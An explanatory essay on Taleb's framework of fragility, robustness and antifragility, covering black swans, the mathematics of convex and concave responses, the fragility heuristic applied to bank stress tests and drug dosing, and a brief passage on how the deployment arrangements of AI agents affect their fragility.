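# Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility: Taleb's Framework and the Deployment of AI Agents

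## Taleb's three categories

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader, sorts things into three categories by how they respond to volatility, meaning variation in the conditions around them. Volatility harms fragile things, makes little difference to robust things, and benefits antifragile ones. Taleb coined the word "antifragility" for the third category. He applies the scheme to tea cups, human bodies, careers, banks and states. Engineers, biologists and risk analysts have since used it in their own fields.

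Taleb's idea came from trading options, which give their holder the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something at a fixed price. The holder can lose no more than the option's price but can gain many times that from a big enough market swing, so an option becomes more valuable as its market becomes more volatile. Taleb (2013), in *How Things Gain from Disorder*, a talk at Stanford University, recalled that he had traded options for twenty-one years before he noticed, while looking at an ugly tea cup, that fragility was the reverse of owning an option, because the cup could only lose from an earthquake. Taleb (2011), in *Antifragility*, a short essay for the website Edge, had already proposed the word "antifragile" for things that benefit from variability on average. The book *Antifragile: Things That Gain from Disorder* followed in November 2012.

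The book takes up a question left open by Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007), which argued that rare events of enormous effect shape much of history and that nobody can forecast them. Many readers accepted this argument but did not know how to act on it. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the finance professor Richard Herring told Taleb that people who think seriously about a black swan end up asking, "What in the world do I do with it?" In *Learning to Love Volatility*, Taleb (2012) wrote that some readers thought he wanted better forecasts of black swans, while others wondered whether to give up. His own answer was to build institutions that survive such events, or even gain from them.

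This answer rests on Taleb's claim that it is far easier to tell whether something is fragile than to predict the event that will harm it. He makes the claim in a passage of *Antifragile* that Farnam Street's *A Definition of Antifragile and its Implications* reproduces, and he explained it to Herring with the example of a weak bridge. Nobody can say which truck will bring the bridge down, but an inspector can see that the foundations are poor and call for repairs. The example supports the claim only in part, because an inspector who looks at foundations has already assumed that the danger is weight or moving ground, and the shock that matters may be one the inspector never thought to test for. Taleb's approach spares people from estimating when a shock will come and how likely it is, but somebody still has to imagine what kinds of shock there are.

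### The glass, the rock and the Hydra

The first chapter, which Random House has released as *Between Damocles and Hydra*, opens with someone mailing champagne glasses to a cousin in Siberia in a parcel stamped "fragile". Taleb asks what the exact opposite of that stamp would be. His answer is "please mishandle", on a parcel whose contents improve when it is dropped or kicked. Nearly everyone says "robust" or "solid" instead, but a robust parcel needs no stamp, since rough handling makes no difference to it.

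The glass is fragile. Volatility harms it and never improves it, and large shocks do disproportionately more harm than small ones. A glass can take thousands of light knocks without visible damage and then break from one hard blow.

A thing is best called robust when volatility within a stated range has little effect on it. Taleb gave a rock as an example in Reason's interview *How Debt Ruins Systems*, where he also called diamond perfectly robust. That is an overstatement, since a gem cutter can split a diamond with one well-aimed blow, and *Antifragile* treats perfect robustness as unattainable. Taleb puts the resilient in the same category, along with the Phoenix, which rises from its ashes exactly as it was. Other writers define resilience more broadly.

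Taleb illustrates the antifragile with the Hydra, a serpent in Greek myth that grows two heads in place of each one it loses.

In Taleb's summary, the fragile parcel is at best unharmed, the robust one is unharmed either way, and the antifragile one is at worst unharmed. Taken literally, hardly anything outside mythology is antifragile by this standard. The Edge essay sets a looser one, benefit on average, which allows for losses along the way. Most of Taleb's real examples involve such losses. An options holder may lose the price of many contracts between gains, and someone who lifts weights is sore and weak for a day or two before growing stronger. A usable definition therefore requires that an antifragile thing gain from volatility over a stated range and that something limit its losses when the outcome is bad.

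A stressor is any shock, error, attack or variation in conditions that acts on a system, whether accidental or deliberate. Knocks, sword strokes and market swings are all stressors.

### Fat tails and black swans

How long a fragile thing lasts depends mainly on how large the largest stressor that reaches it can be. At Stanford, Taleb asked his audience to imagine a thousand people picked at random from around the world, and then to add the heaviest person alive. That person would make up about 0.3 per cent of the total weight, or about 0.03 per cent in a group of ten thousand. No one person can change the total much, so the average of a large sample is a reliable guide.

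In wealth and markets, by contrast, a few extreme cases can account for a large share of the total. Taleb said that, of some 12,000 listed companies, between 50 and 100 made up half of the market's value in some years, and 300 to 400 did in others. He also showed 57 years of daily price changes in a portfolio of options on remote events. A single day accounted for between 80 and 99 per cent of the variation, depending on the holdings. When Taleb was new to trading, a more experienced trader illustrated this with a colleague named Ed, who had made seven million in seven years and lost it in seven seconds.

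A probability distribution has a fat tail when extreme events carry much of the total effect. Fragility is a property of the thing those events strike. A fragile glass may last for decades in a house where it never takes more than a light knock. Where the tail is fat, a long period without a hard knock is poor evidence that the glass is safe, because the rare knock that would break it may not have happened yet.

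A black swan is a rare, high-impact event that the observer's model left out or treated as negligible. The name comes from the Old World belief that all swans were white, which lasted until Europeans found black ones in Australia. In "On the Plumage of Birds", the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Taleb lists three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly pointed to the event, its impact is extreme, and people afterwards make up explanations that make it look predictable. He includes good events as well as disasters, so the spread of the internet and the First World War both qualify.

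Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them, and Taleb regards the search for an "objective" black swan as the most severe mistake in readings of his book. When Herring asked whether the Arab uprisings then under way were black swans, Taleb said no, because people who knew the region well could see them coming. Taleb thereby concedes something to forecasters. If better knowledge can make an event foreseeable, then some black swans result only from ignorance, and an organisation can face fewer of them by learning more. Taleb's case depends on the events that even well-informed people cannot foresee.

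### The banker and the taxi driver

A fragile thing can look safer than a sturdier one for years. Taleb illustrates this in *Antifragile* with identical twins from Cyprus, whom The Independent's *Nassim Taleb* introduces as John, a bank clerk, and George, a taxi driver. The blogger Scott Alexander retells the story with his own figures in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. John's bank pays him $3,000 every month. George also averages $3,000 a month, but he earns much more when a big convention is in town and much less in a downturn. John's salary protects him only from small variations, not from volatility in general as he believes. If a large enough shock sinks the bank, his income drops from $3,000 to nothing in a day.

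Suppose a statistician compared the brothers' earnings over ten years in which the bank stayed sound. John's 120 payments would be identical, and anyone who measured risk by past variation would rate his income as safer than George's. But John's whole risk comes from an event that did not happen in those years. George has been learning from his bad weeks. When trade drops in one neighbourhood he tries another, and if fares keep falling he can cut his spending or take up courier work. John gets no such warnings and has no practice in acting on them.

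The story is weak evidence because it is a parable, without data on what bank clerks and drivers earn over a lifetime. Alexander also points out that wages may already compensate for the difference in risk, since investment bankers earn a lot partly because they may lose their jobs after a few years. George's income isn't completely safe either. An illness could stop it as suddenly as a bank failure stops John's, and a cheap rival to taxis would reduce the income of every driver in the city at once.

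Taleb's warning about smoothness survives these objections, and forests support it better than John's salary does. In the Global Observatory's interview *Risk and Robustness* (2014), Taleb argues that fires in an untended forest flare and die down with little harm, while in a forest where people put out every small fire, the first one beyond their control destroys everything. Tinder piles up on the ground, as Alexander explains, so suppressing small fires makes the eventual fire worse. John's salary has no comparable effect, because a steady wage does not make a bank more likely to fail. It may, however, make John more reliant on the wage, if he takes on a mortgage that assumes it will continue and never learns a second trade.

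Smoothing out small variations can therefore do harm by letting a large loss build up, or by hiding it from people who might otherwise have prepared. Where neither happens, a steady income is not itself a problem. Taleb extends the argument to governments that enforce calm, and to size and centralisation generally, where the evidence is of a different kind.

### System, stressor and range

John is well protected against a slow month but badly exposed to the loss of his employer, so calling him "fragile" without naming the stressor conveys little. Each use of the three labels needs to specify a system, a stressor and a range.

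The choice of system matters because harm to a part can benefit the whole. As Alexander summarises Taleb, each individual organism is fragile, but evolution is antifragile because the deaths of the less fit strengthen the larger system.

Whether something is fragile, robust or antifragile depends on the stressor, so the stressor needs to be named. Taleb illustrated this by accident at Stanford, after his computer and his copy of the book had both got wet. The computer kept malfunctioning, but he remarked that he could still read the book. Paper is more robust than a computer to water, but not to a lit match. Similarly, the Hydra is antifragile only to blades. In the myth, Heracles defeats it by searing each neck with fire before new heads can grow.

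Calling something fragile or antifragile is most misleading when the range of stress is left out. Taleb told Reason that antifragile things like stress "up to a point", and the Edge essay makes the same reservation about evolution and living organisms. Exercise, for example, strengthens a heart over some range of exertion, but beyond that range it can kill. The Edge essay also describes an investment portfolio that suffers slightly from a small fall in the market but is not fragile to an extremely large one, so testing it only with small shocks would give it the wrong label. Yet when Walter Kemp, who conducted the Global Observatory interview, asked whether there is a threshold beyond which volatility becomes dangerous, Taleb answered "No, it's the exact opposite" and went on to forest fires. His answer is a fair reminder that too little volatility can also be dangerous, but as a reply to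 Kemp's question it contradicts his own definition.

Without the three specifications, a label may reflect little more than its author's tastes. Alexander complains that *Antifragile* classes Spartan foot soldiers as antifragile and bloggers as fragile without arguing for either. He points out that the soldiers needed flat, open ground and an unbroken line, whereas his own readership soared in every recent crisis. Specifying the stressor and the range would make both classifications checkable.

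### AI agents and their deployers

When a member of the Stanford audience asked Taleb about the growing use of probabilistic AI for prediction, he replied that it suits small problems without large tail effects and fails where rare events dominate. An AI agent is a system that goes beyond prediction to pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. A chatbot might draft a reply to a customer who wants a refund, while an agent can look up the order, issue the money and close the case. The organisation that puts the agent to work, called its deployer, chooses a supplier for the underlying model, which the supplier may later change or withdraw, and connects tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. The deployer also grants permissions for what the agent may read, alter or spend, and decides which actions need a person's approval and who reviews the rest.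 It cannot foresee every odd document, broken tool or hostile message the agent will meet, and because the agent acts on what it reads, one misreading can affect many later steps before anyone checks. Suppose a vendor changes the layout of its bills, and an agent that pays a company's invoices mistakes the account number for the amount due. If a clerk must sign payments above a few hundred dollars, the error delays the company by an afternoon, but without that limit the same error by the same model may lose it a great deal of money overnight. Fragility therefore depends on the whole arrangement of model, tools, permissions and reviewers.

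## The mathematics of fragility

*On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles* (Taleb, 2012), a draft chapter of *Antifragile*, starts its account of fragility with a story from the rabbinical literature. A king swears in anger to crush his son with a large stone, then calms down but cannot break his oath. An adviser tells him to cut the stone into pebbles and pelt the boy with those. Together the pebbles weigh as much as the stone but do far less harm, so harm must grow faster than a stone's weight.

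A response function, written f(x), gives a system's gain or loss for each size x of a stressor. For the king's son, the graph is a curve that gets steeper as the stone gets heavier, so a ten-pound stone does more than twice the harm of a five-pound one. If harm were proportional to weight, the graph would be a straight line and the ten-pound stone would do exactly twice the harm. Damage to a car follows the same kind of curve, since one crash into a wall at fifty miles per hour does more damage than ten crashes at five.

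Taleb argues that large shocks must do disproportionately more harm than small ones to any fragile thing still in one piece, because small shocks are so much more common. The earth has about eight thousand tremors below magnitude 2 every day. If a one-millimetre hop did a proportional share of the damage of a thirty-foot fall, walking around the living room would kill a person within hours. The argument works for bodies and cups, which take countless tiny knocks, but not for everything that wears out. The sole of a shoe loses material roughly in proportion to the distance walked, yet it lasts for years because each step removes so little. Taleb would not call the sole fragile, so disproportionate harm is part of his definition of fragility rather than a discovery about breakable things.

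### Jensen's inequality and the local test

Count outcomes as gains, so that harm is a negative number. A response is concave where its graph bends downward, like a frown, and convex where it bends upward, like a smile. In 1906 the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published the inequality that links these shapes to variation. If f is convex and X varies at random, then

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]),

where E means the average, weighted by probability. The average of the responses is at least as good as the response to the average. For a concave f the inequality runs the other way, and for a straight line the two sides are equal.

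Taleb (2018), in *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine*, gives a local version that needs only three values of the function. Take a stressor of size x, move it up and down by the same amount d, and compute

J = [f(x + d) + f(x − d)] / 2 − f(x).

Mathematicians call this difference, J, the Jensen gap. If J is positive, the system does better on average when the stressor alternates between x + d and x − d than when it stays at x, and if J is negative, it does worse. As long as the stressor stays within a range where f is convex, more variation (a larger d) raises the average result or leaves it unchanged.

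Road traffic is an example of the concave case. Taleb points out that traffic moves more slowly with 90,000 cars in one hour and 110,000 in the next than with 100,000 in both, and he guesses that ten per cent more cars can lengthen a trip by half. Suppose a drive to the airport takes 30 minutes with 90,000 cars on the road, 32 with 100,000 and 48 with 110,000. The average drive then takes 39 minutes over the two uneven hours, seven more than over the even ones, although the total number of cars is the same. If we count travel time as a negative gain, the three times become −30, −32 and −48, and J is −7.

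Taleb writes that the test cannot apply where nobody can quantify the response, which rules out many of the things that *Antifragile* labels fragile, robust or antifragile.

The sign of J also depends on the choice of x and d. Suppose a cup worth 10 survives any blow below a force of 5 and breaks at any blow above it. At x = 4 and d = 2, a blow of 2 does nothing and a blow of 6 costs 10, for an average of −5. A steady blow of 4 costs nothing, so J is −5 and the cup looks fragile. At x = 6 with the same d, the average is again −5, but a steady blow of 6 costs 10, so J is +5 and the cup looks antifragile. Variation helps in the second case only because the average blow would have broken the cup anyway.

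### Fragility below a threshold

Jensen's inequality is about averages, but the owner of a bridge or a bank worries mostly about the worst outcomes. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) therefore defines fragility by how much worse the worst outcomes get when ordinary variation increases.

Let X be an outcome counted as a gain, let p(x) be its probability density, and let Ω be a reference value at the centre of the distribution. Choose a threshold K below Ω, such as the loss at which a bank fails. The shortfall below K is

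ξ = ∫ (Ω − x) p(x) dx, for x from −∞ to K.

Each outcome worse than K contributes its distance below the centre, multiplied by its probability. Outcomes better than K contribute nothing.

Risk managers usually define "expected shortfall" differently, as the average loss when the outcome is worse than K. Suppose that one firm has a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 and another has a 10 per cent chance, with Ω at zero. The usual measure is 100 for both, but ξ is 1 for the first and 10 for the second. Taleb and Douady also prefer ξ to the probability of crossing K, which does not measure how large the loss would be.

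The spread of the distribution's lower half is the same integral carried all the way up to the centre:

s⁻ = ∫ (Ω − x) p(x) dx, for x from −∞ to Ω.

Statisticians call this a semi-deviation. Because it adds up plain distances and not their squares, it stays finite for many fat-tailed distributions whose variance is infinite. Fragility at K is then the rate at which the shortfall grows as this spread grows:

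V = ∂ξ / ∂s⁻.

Option traders call the sensitivity of an option's price to volatility "vega", so Taleb and Douady describe V as the vega of the left tail, the region of large losses. They also speak of K-fragility because the definition depends on K.

Suppose a trading desk's monthly results follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, and a loss of 30 would close the desk. Then s⁻ is 3.99 and the shortfall below −30, ξ, is 0.044. If the standard deviation is really 12.5, s⁻ rises by a quarter to 4.99, but ξ rises more than sixfold to 0.280. A modest error in estimating ordinary variation therefore produces a large error in estimating the losses that could close the desk. Dividing the increase in ξ by the increase in s⁻ gives a fragility of about 0.24.

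One exposure can be more fragile than another at a mild threshold and less fragile at a severe one, so robustness has to be defined over a range of thresholds. Taleb and Douady call a distribution robust below K if V stays under a chosen bound at every threshold from K downward. They leave the choice of bound to whoever bears the losses.

### Four payoff types

Taleb and Douady sort responses into four types according to whether the tail of losses and the tail of gains are fat or thin.

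| Type | Tail of losses | Tail of gains | Shape of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fragile | Fat | Fat | Concave for losses, convex for gains |
| 2. Fragile | Fat | Thin | Concave |
| 3. Robust | Thin | Thin | Convex for losses, concave for gains |
| 4. Antifragile | Thin | Fat, and fatter than the tail of losses | Convex |

Someone who sells insurance against a market crash has the second type of payoff, with a small steady income and an occasional enormous loss. If the seller spends that income on options that pay off in a boom, the combined payoff is of the first type. A bet with a fixed stake and a fixed prize is robust because both the loss and the gain are capped at known amounts. Someone who only buys an option has the fourth type.

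The first type counts as fragile despite its large gains, because someone already wiped out by a loss cannot benefit from later gains. For the same reason, antifragility is more than the reverse of fragility. Suppose a contract pays two dollars for every dollar a share rises and costs one dollar for every dollar it falls. The response is convex. Equal swings of $10 up and down bring an average gain of $5, and swings of $100 bring an average gain of $50, so by the local test more volatility is always better. But a holder with savings of $60 goes bankrupt the first time the share falls by $100, and the chance of such a fall grows with the number of trials.

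Taleb and Douady set two conditions for antifragility. Below the centre, the payoff must be robust, so that a wider spread adds only a limited amount to the losses. Above the centre, over a stated range, the payoff must respond to upward variation at least as strongly as the stressor does, after an adjustment for scale. Measuring antifragility therefore takes at least two numbers, while measuring fragility at a given threshold takes one. The option meets the first condition because its buyer can lose only the price, and it also meets the second.

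Some later writers require more than a good response to variation. *Beyond Resilience* (2026), a paper on the cybersecurity of infrastructure, counts a system as antifragile only if it also performs better when tested again after a disruption. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026), which applies the curvature test to groups of AI agents, treats a favourable curve only as a sign that later improvement is possible. Writers disagree about whether a good response to variation and improvement after damage should share one name.

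### The transfer theorem

There are rarely enough records of catastrophic outcomes to estimate V directly, so Taleb and Douady look at how a system responds to an outside source of stress, as a house responds to earthquakes. They call fragility measured this way inherited fragility, and their fragility transfer theorem connects it to the shape of the response.

Let X be the outcome at the source, say the return on a market, and let Y = f(X) be what the system makes of it. The theorem has several conditions:

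- f has a second derivative, written f″;
- f rises steadily for all x below Ω;
- f leaves the centre where it is, so that f(Ω) = Ω;
- a wider spread at the source makes it more likely that X falls below any given level under Ω.

Then Y is more fragile at the threshold f(K) than X is at K if, and only if,

∫ H(x) f″(x) dx < 0, for x from −∞ to Ω.

The second derivative is negative where f is concave. The weight H(x) depends on K and on the distribution of X, and Taleb and Douady build it from the prices of two kinds of insurance. The first is a contract with price P(x) that pays the amount by which the outcome falls below x. The second is a similar contract with price Q(x) that pays only if the outcome is also below K. H(x) is the ratio for Q minus the ratio for P, where each ratio is the rate at which the contract's price rises as the distribution widens, divided by the same rate for the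 contract set at Ω.

A system adds to the fragility of its source when its response is concave on average, with weights set by the threshold K. A second theorem gives a condition that is easier to check. If K lies far enough below the centre (about 1.6 standard deviations for a bell curve), H is positive from the extreme losses up to some point κ between K and Ω. A response that is concave up to κ and linear from there to the centre then always increases fragility.

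Suppose a fund owns the trading desk described above. The fund bears the desk's losses one for one down to −20. Beyond that point, its lenders demand their money back, and each further unit the desk loses costs the fund three. When the desk loses 30, the fund loses 50. The fund's response bends downward at −20, well inside the region of large losses, so the theorem applies once the sharp corner is smoothed, and the fund is more fragile than the desk.

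Concavity reliably indicates fragility only when it lies among the large losses. H is negative between κ and the centre of the distribution, so concavity there lowers the measured fragility. A response that is concave near the centre and linear through the large losses can therefore come out as less fragile than its source. Taleb and Douady understate the importance of where the curve bends when they summarise inherited fragility as equivalent to concavity on the left side of the distribution.

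### A deficit forecast

The same curvature can make a forecast wrong even when the forecaster is right on average. In Taleb and Douady's example, a government expects unemployment to average 9 per cent over the next three years and uses its economic model to forecast a budget deficit of 200 billion. Over such periods, however, unemployment has typically differed from its average by one percentage point. The model gives a deficit of 75 billion at 8 per cent unemployment and 550 billion at 10 per cent. A one-point rise therefore adds 350 billion to the deficit, far more than the 125 billion that a one-point fall removes.

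The average of the two outer balances is

(−75 − 550) / 2 = −312.5 billion,

which is 112.5 billion worse than the single forecast. An official who checked only whether the unemployment forecast was unbiased would find nothing wrong with it.

The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that unemployment is equally likely to be 8 or 10 per cent and has no chance of being 9 per cent. If it had a one-in-two chance of being 9 per cent and a one-in-four chance of each outer value, the average balance would be −256.25 billion and the error would be half as large. The curvature alone is enough to show that the forecast is too optimistic, but the size of the error depends on how likely each level of unemployment is.

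### The detection heuristic

Taleb and Douady turn the calculation into a quick test for hidden fragility. The tester first identifies the parameters that materially affect the result and checks whether the people who assessed the risk allowed them to vary. If they did not, Taleb and Douady would stop there and declare the risk grossly mismeasured. Otherwise, the tester raises and lowers each parameter by the same amount, averages the two results, and flags the parameter if that average differs significantly from the result at its original value.

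Their main example is a bank that has tested itself against a 15 per cent fall in the stock market. They propose that it repeat the calculation for falls of 10 and 20 per cent. Suppose the bank loses 3 billion at 10 per cent, 5 billion at 15 and 12 billion at 20. Compared with the 15 per cent fall, it loses 2 billion less in the milder case and 7 billion more in the harsher one, so J is (2 − 7)/2 = −2.5 billion. Losses are accelerating just beyond the 15 per cent fall that the bank originally tested.

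*A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* (Taleb, Canetti and colleagues, 2012) applies the method to a stress test of twelve large American banks. The International Monetary Fund published it as a working paper, not as the Fund's own view. The central scenario was five years of almost no economic growth, and the outcome was each bank's Tier 1 ratio, which is core capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. In that scenario, Bank 1 ended with a ratio of 1.639 per cent. The ratio was 0.373 per cent when output was 1.5 percentage points lower and 2.835 per cent when it was 1.5 points higher. These two ratios average 1.604 per cent, so the gap from the central result is −0.035 percentage points. Doubling the change in output widened the gap to −0.141 points.

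Ranking the banks by this gap gave a different order from the ordinary stress test. Bank 3 was the seventh worst hit in the central scenario but the most fragile of the twelve to a change in growth. Bank 6 was the second worst hit but the eighth most fragile. A few banks had slightly positive gaps, because their assets shrank as loans went bad and they needed less capital to cover the rest.

The test also leaves out harm that grows in proportion to the shock. Bank 6's capital ratio fell by about 15 percentage points in the central scenario, yet its gap for a small change in growth was almost zero. Taleb and colleagues call a gap of zero "robust", but it means only that losses are proportional, and proportional losses can still make a bank fail. Taleb and Douady argue that the test can leave out proportional harm because it happens often, so people notice it and fix it early. That is reasonable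 for a leaking pipe but much less so for a five-year stagnation, which few bank managers will have lived through.

### What the heuristic needs in order to work

Taleb and Douady describe the heuristic as free of both models and probabilities. Taleb compares it to a faulty tape measure, which gives the wrong height for a child but can still show whether the child is growing. This holds if the tape is wrong by the same amount each time, but a tape that stretches a little more with every use could hide the growth. Taleb and colleagues state the corresponding conditions for the heuristic in a footnote: the distribution of losses must have a single peak, the model's bias must not change from too high to too low, and the higher-order differences must not have opposite signs. Taleb and Douady also list "paradoxical effects", in which the tail changes direction as the spread grows. If the tail first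 fattens and then thins, the measured fragility is higher than the real one. They warn that the opposite can also happen, producing a dangerous underestimate.

The heuristic also requires knowing how the bank responds to stress. For a crisis that has not happened, that response comes from a model, so the tester is measuring the model's curvature. In the twelve-bank exercise, Taleb and colleagues assumed that a bank's borrowing costs rise faster as its capital falls, which bends the curve downward before anyone applies the heuristic. Had they left out that assumption and the feedback between banks and the wider economy, the same banks' responses would probably have looked closer to linear, and the banks therefore safer. The method is "model-free" only in the sense that it works with any model, and the tester still needs one whose errors do not hide the curvature.

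The choice of range is just as important. If a bank has sold insurance against a market fall of more than 40 per cent, testing falls of 10, 15 and 20 per cent would reveal nothing about that contract. Nor would testing the wider falls of 25 and 30 per cent that Taleb and Douady suggest. Taleb and colleagues admit there is no obvious rule for when to stop widening the range. In practice they base its width on past variation. In a companion study of public debt, they used each country's growth record from 1981 to 2010, so their choice of d included information about probabilities.

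Taleb and Douady acknowledge that their method cannot detect risks from a variable that nobody thought to include. Their example is a model of option prices that leaves out the chance that the other party defaults. Varying the remaining parameters will not reveal that risk. They reply that models usually contain too many variables, not too few. That is a fair point about overfitted statistical models, but it does little to help a bank that fails because its model left out one important variable.

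The claim that the test needs no probabilities is therefore correct in a narrow sense. If the right variable has been chosen, the response to it is known, and the curve bends only one way over the range considered, the sign of J shows whether variation helps or harms without any estimate of how likely each outcome is. This is useful when the probabilities of rare events can't be estimated reliably. But how much capital a bank should hold, or which of two fragile things to repair first, also depends on how often the stressor occurs and how large it gets.

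Taleb and Douady went further in 2012 and wrote that the heuristic outperforms all other commonly used measures of risk. They dismissed two of the standard measures as "totally ineffective, no need for further discussion here", but offered no data comparing the methods. They mentioned Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that got into serious trouble soon after passing a stress test, but did not calculate what their method would have shown for it. A proper comparison would rank many banks by each method before a crisis and see which ranking best matched the failures. Taleb and colleagues did not do this for their twelve banks either, and claimed only a rough ordering of fragility. Because the heuristic starts from the output of a stress test, it is better understood as an addition to stress testing than as a rival. In the abstract of the 2014 version of *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection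 of (Anti)Fragility*, Taleb and Douady make the more modest claim that the method "improves on stress testing".

### When a negative gap is good news

A positive J is favourable when the function measures gains, as it has so far, but unfavourable when it measures something bad. In the study of public debt, the outcome was debt as a percentage of national income. For one country, a large negative shock to growth added 80.1 points of debt, while an equally large positive shock removed 63.1. J was half the difference, +8.5, which indicated fragility.

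Taleb and West (2023), in *Working With Convex Responses*, compare giving a cancer patient two equal doses of a drug with giving a high dose followed by a low one with the same total, for instance 120 per cent of the usual amount and then 80. They compute the gap in the ordinary way, but f is the size of the tumour after treatment, which makes the sign easier to misread. A negative value is desirable because it means the uneven schedule leaves a smaller tumour.

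In their model the tumour grows or shrinks exponentially at a rate γ(x) that depends on the dose x. Uneven dosing wins if the average of γ(x + d) and γ(x − d) is lower than γ(x), in other words if the extra killing from the high dose outweighs what the low dose gives up. To find where this happens they use the Hill function, a standard S-shaped curve for the effect of a drug. The curve is convex at low doses and concave at high ones, and it changes over at

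x* = C [(n − 1) / (n + 1)]^(1/n),

where C is the dose with half the maximum effect and n sets the steepness. With their illustrative values of 10 for both, x* is about 9.8. On that curve a steady dose of 8 has 9.7 per cent of the maximum effect, while alternating between 7 and 9 averages 14.3 per cent. At a dose of 12 the advantage reverses: the steady dose reaches 86.1 per cent, and alternating between 11 and 13 averages 82.7.

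Taleb and West's definition implies that the gap is approximately +(d²/2) f″(x) for small d, but their paper prints the expression with a minus sign. The paper also describes the Hill function as measuring the survival of cancer cells, although with the values it uses, the function rises with the dose, as the drug's effect would. Neither error changes the basic comparison of three values, but a reader who relied on the printed approximation would recommend the wrong schedule.

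Taleb and West show that the response of a tumour containing both drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells can switch between convex and concave several times as the dose changes, so a result at one dose may not hold at another. The best evidence they cite for uneven dosing is a study in mice by Zhang and colleagues, in which weekly treatment for lung cancer left less tumour than daily treatment with the same total dose. The difference must come from the timing, though timing can matter for reasons other than curvature. Healthy tissue also has a response curve. If side effects accelerate with the dose, the schedule that works best against the tumour may be the hardest on the patient, and Taleb and West suggest breaks between treatments to limit that harm.

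Taleb and West call the cell population antifragile when uneven dosing shrinks it more than even dosing does, which is confusing because the variation harms the cells. *A concept of antifragility for dynamical systems* (2024) avoids this problem by defining antifragility relative to whoever stands to gain. A convex growth rate is antifragile for a tumour if growth counts as its reward. Since growth is harmful to the patient, the rate must be concave to be antifragile for them.

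## How systems gain from disorder, and how this differs from resilience

The curvature of a system's response can show that the system gains from variation, but not how. Taleb's examples rely on at least three mechanisms: optionality, selection among many units, and overcompensation after moderate stress. They differ in what gets lost in the process and in how much disorder they can tolerate.

### Optionality

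Optionality is the ability to take a gain if it appears without bearing the matching loss. Scott Alexander's review in Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with an option on oil. Oil costs $10 today, and for $1 a buyer gets the right to buy it at $10 in a year. If the price rises to $12, the buyer buys at $10, sells at $12 and ends up $1 ahead after the cost of the option. If the price falls to $8, the buyer lets the option lapse and ends up $1 behind. If both moves are equally likely, the buyer breaks even on average.

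Suppose the price moves by 1000 per cent. A rise to $110 leaves the buyer $99 ahead. A fall to −$90 is hardly realistic, but even then the buyer would lose only $1. If the two are equally likely, the average gain is $49. For an equally likely rise or fall of v dollars, the buyer's average result is v/2 − 1. Larger movements raise this average, but it is a profit only when v is more than 2. In a quiet year when oil moves by $1, the average result is a loss of 50 cents.

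Larger swings in the price of oil raise the buyer's average payoff, but the option itself gets no stronger, and a buyer who has a good year gets no better terms the next. The buyer pays the premium every time, so twenty quiet years can cost $20 before a big swing arrives. The gain also depends on the seller's ability to pay. At an oil price of $110, the seller owes $100 on each option, but the buyer may collect nothing if the jump in price has bankrupted the seller.

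Taleb also finds optionality outside markets. Alexander reports that Taleb thinks it reasonable to give a terminal cancer patient an experimental drug, because the patient would die without it and might recover with it. Taleb is much more sceptical of preventive drugs for healthy people, who have more to lose from side effects. Alexander remarks that this makes very sick people antifragile and healthy people fragile, and suspects that Taleb avoids saying so because he uses "antifragile" as a term of praise. But even the dying patient's loss has no firm limit, because a bad drug could spoil or shorten the months that remain.

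Taleb also treats chance discoveries as options. He cites a twenty-year programme that screened more than 144,000 plant extracts, from about 15,000 species, without producing one approved plant-based cancer drug. Researchers had found the vinca alkaloids, a major group of such drugs, by accident in the late 1950s. One failed programme and one lucky find cannot show which approach yields more drugs for the money. More usefully, Taleb argues that an accident has value only if someone follows it up. He complains that academics tend to disregard results they were not looking for, which is like leaving a profitable option unused.

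### Selection among many units

Selection can improve a population more when its members differ more. Suppose a town has ten bakeries, and customers rate the bread at five of them 4 out of 10 and the bread at the other five 8, for an average of 6. The five weaker bakeries close, and newcomers using the better recipes replace them. The average rises to 8, although no surviving baker has improved. If the ratings had been 2 and 10, the average would have risen from 6 to 10.

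A population can therefore improve because its members fail, which is why Taleb can call evolution antifragile and each organism fragile. Alexander finds the same reasoning in Taleb's remarks on start-up companies and small city states, each of which commits to one strategy and may fail because of it. In the bakery example, five owners lost their businesses as the bakeries improved overall, and whether they should bear that loss alone is a separate question.

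Failure improves a population only if the worse members fail more often than the better ones and the newcomers resemble the survivors. A fire that destroyed five bakeries at random would, on average, leave the rating unchanged. A flour shortage that closed all ten would leave no survivors for newcomers to copy. Improvement also stops once every bakery uses the same recipe, until someone tries a new one.

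Alexander worries that Taleb may be wrong about which kind of variation evolution needs. Animals evolve to suit their climate, whether it stays at 70 degrees Fahrenheit or swings wildly. Neither group is better in general, since each would outcompete the other in its own climate. Alexander's charitable reading is that the useful volatility is genetic. Mutations supply the differences that selection acts on, though too many would spoil good adaptations faster than selection could spread them.

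The dodo example Alexander uses to explain Taleb's view supports a similarly limited conclusion. Dodos lived for thousands of years without predators and could not cope when predators arrived. Earlier predators would have killed many dodos and made the species better at surviving predators, but not necessarily a new disease or a change in climate.

### Overcompensation after moderate stress

In exercise, the unit that bears the stress is the one that improves. Lifting a heavy weight strains a muscle, and the body responds by making the muscle stronger than it was before. Alexander adds that occasionally pushing the heart to its limit helps lower the heart rate, whereas someone who treats their body as fragile will probably end up unhealthy.

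In exercise, the load varies, and the body's capacity to bear later loads improves. Exercise also uses energy and causes a few days of soreness and sometimes an injury. The gain stops at a load that tears the tissue, or at a lower load if the body has not recovered from the previous session. Ten hard runs over a month may make a runner fitter, while the same ten runs in two days would probably cause an injury. The gain can also be narrow. Taleb prefers free weights to gym machines because, in his view, a machine strengthens the body for one very specific action.

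A single response curve does not capture this process well. Taleb's local test compares different doses given to the same system, but training changes the system, so a weight that leaves a beginner sore in January may have little effect by June. To detect this change, we have to measure the response to the same weight before and after training. An oil option would show no change on such a test, even though its payoff is convex.

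### What the examples have in common

After describing options, evolution and exercise, Alexander asks whether they really have anything in common. If each is antifragile for its own reasons, a category that includes all three would not be very helpful.

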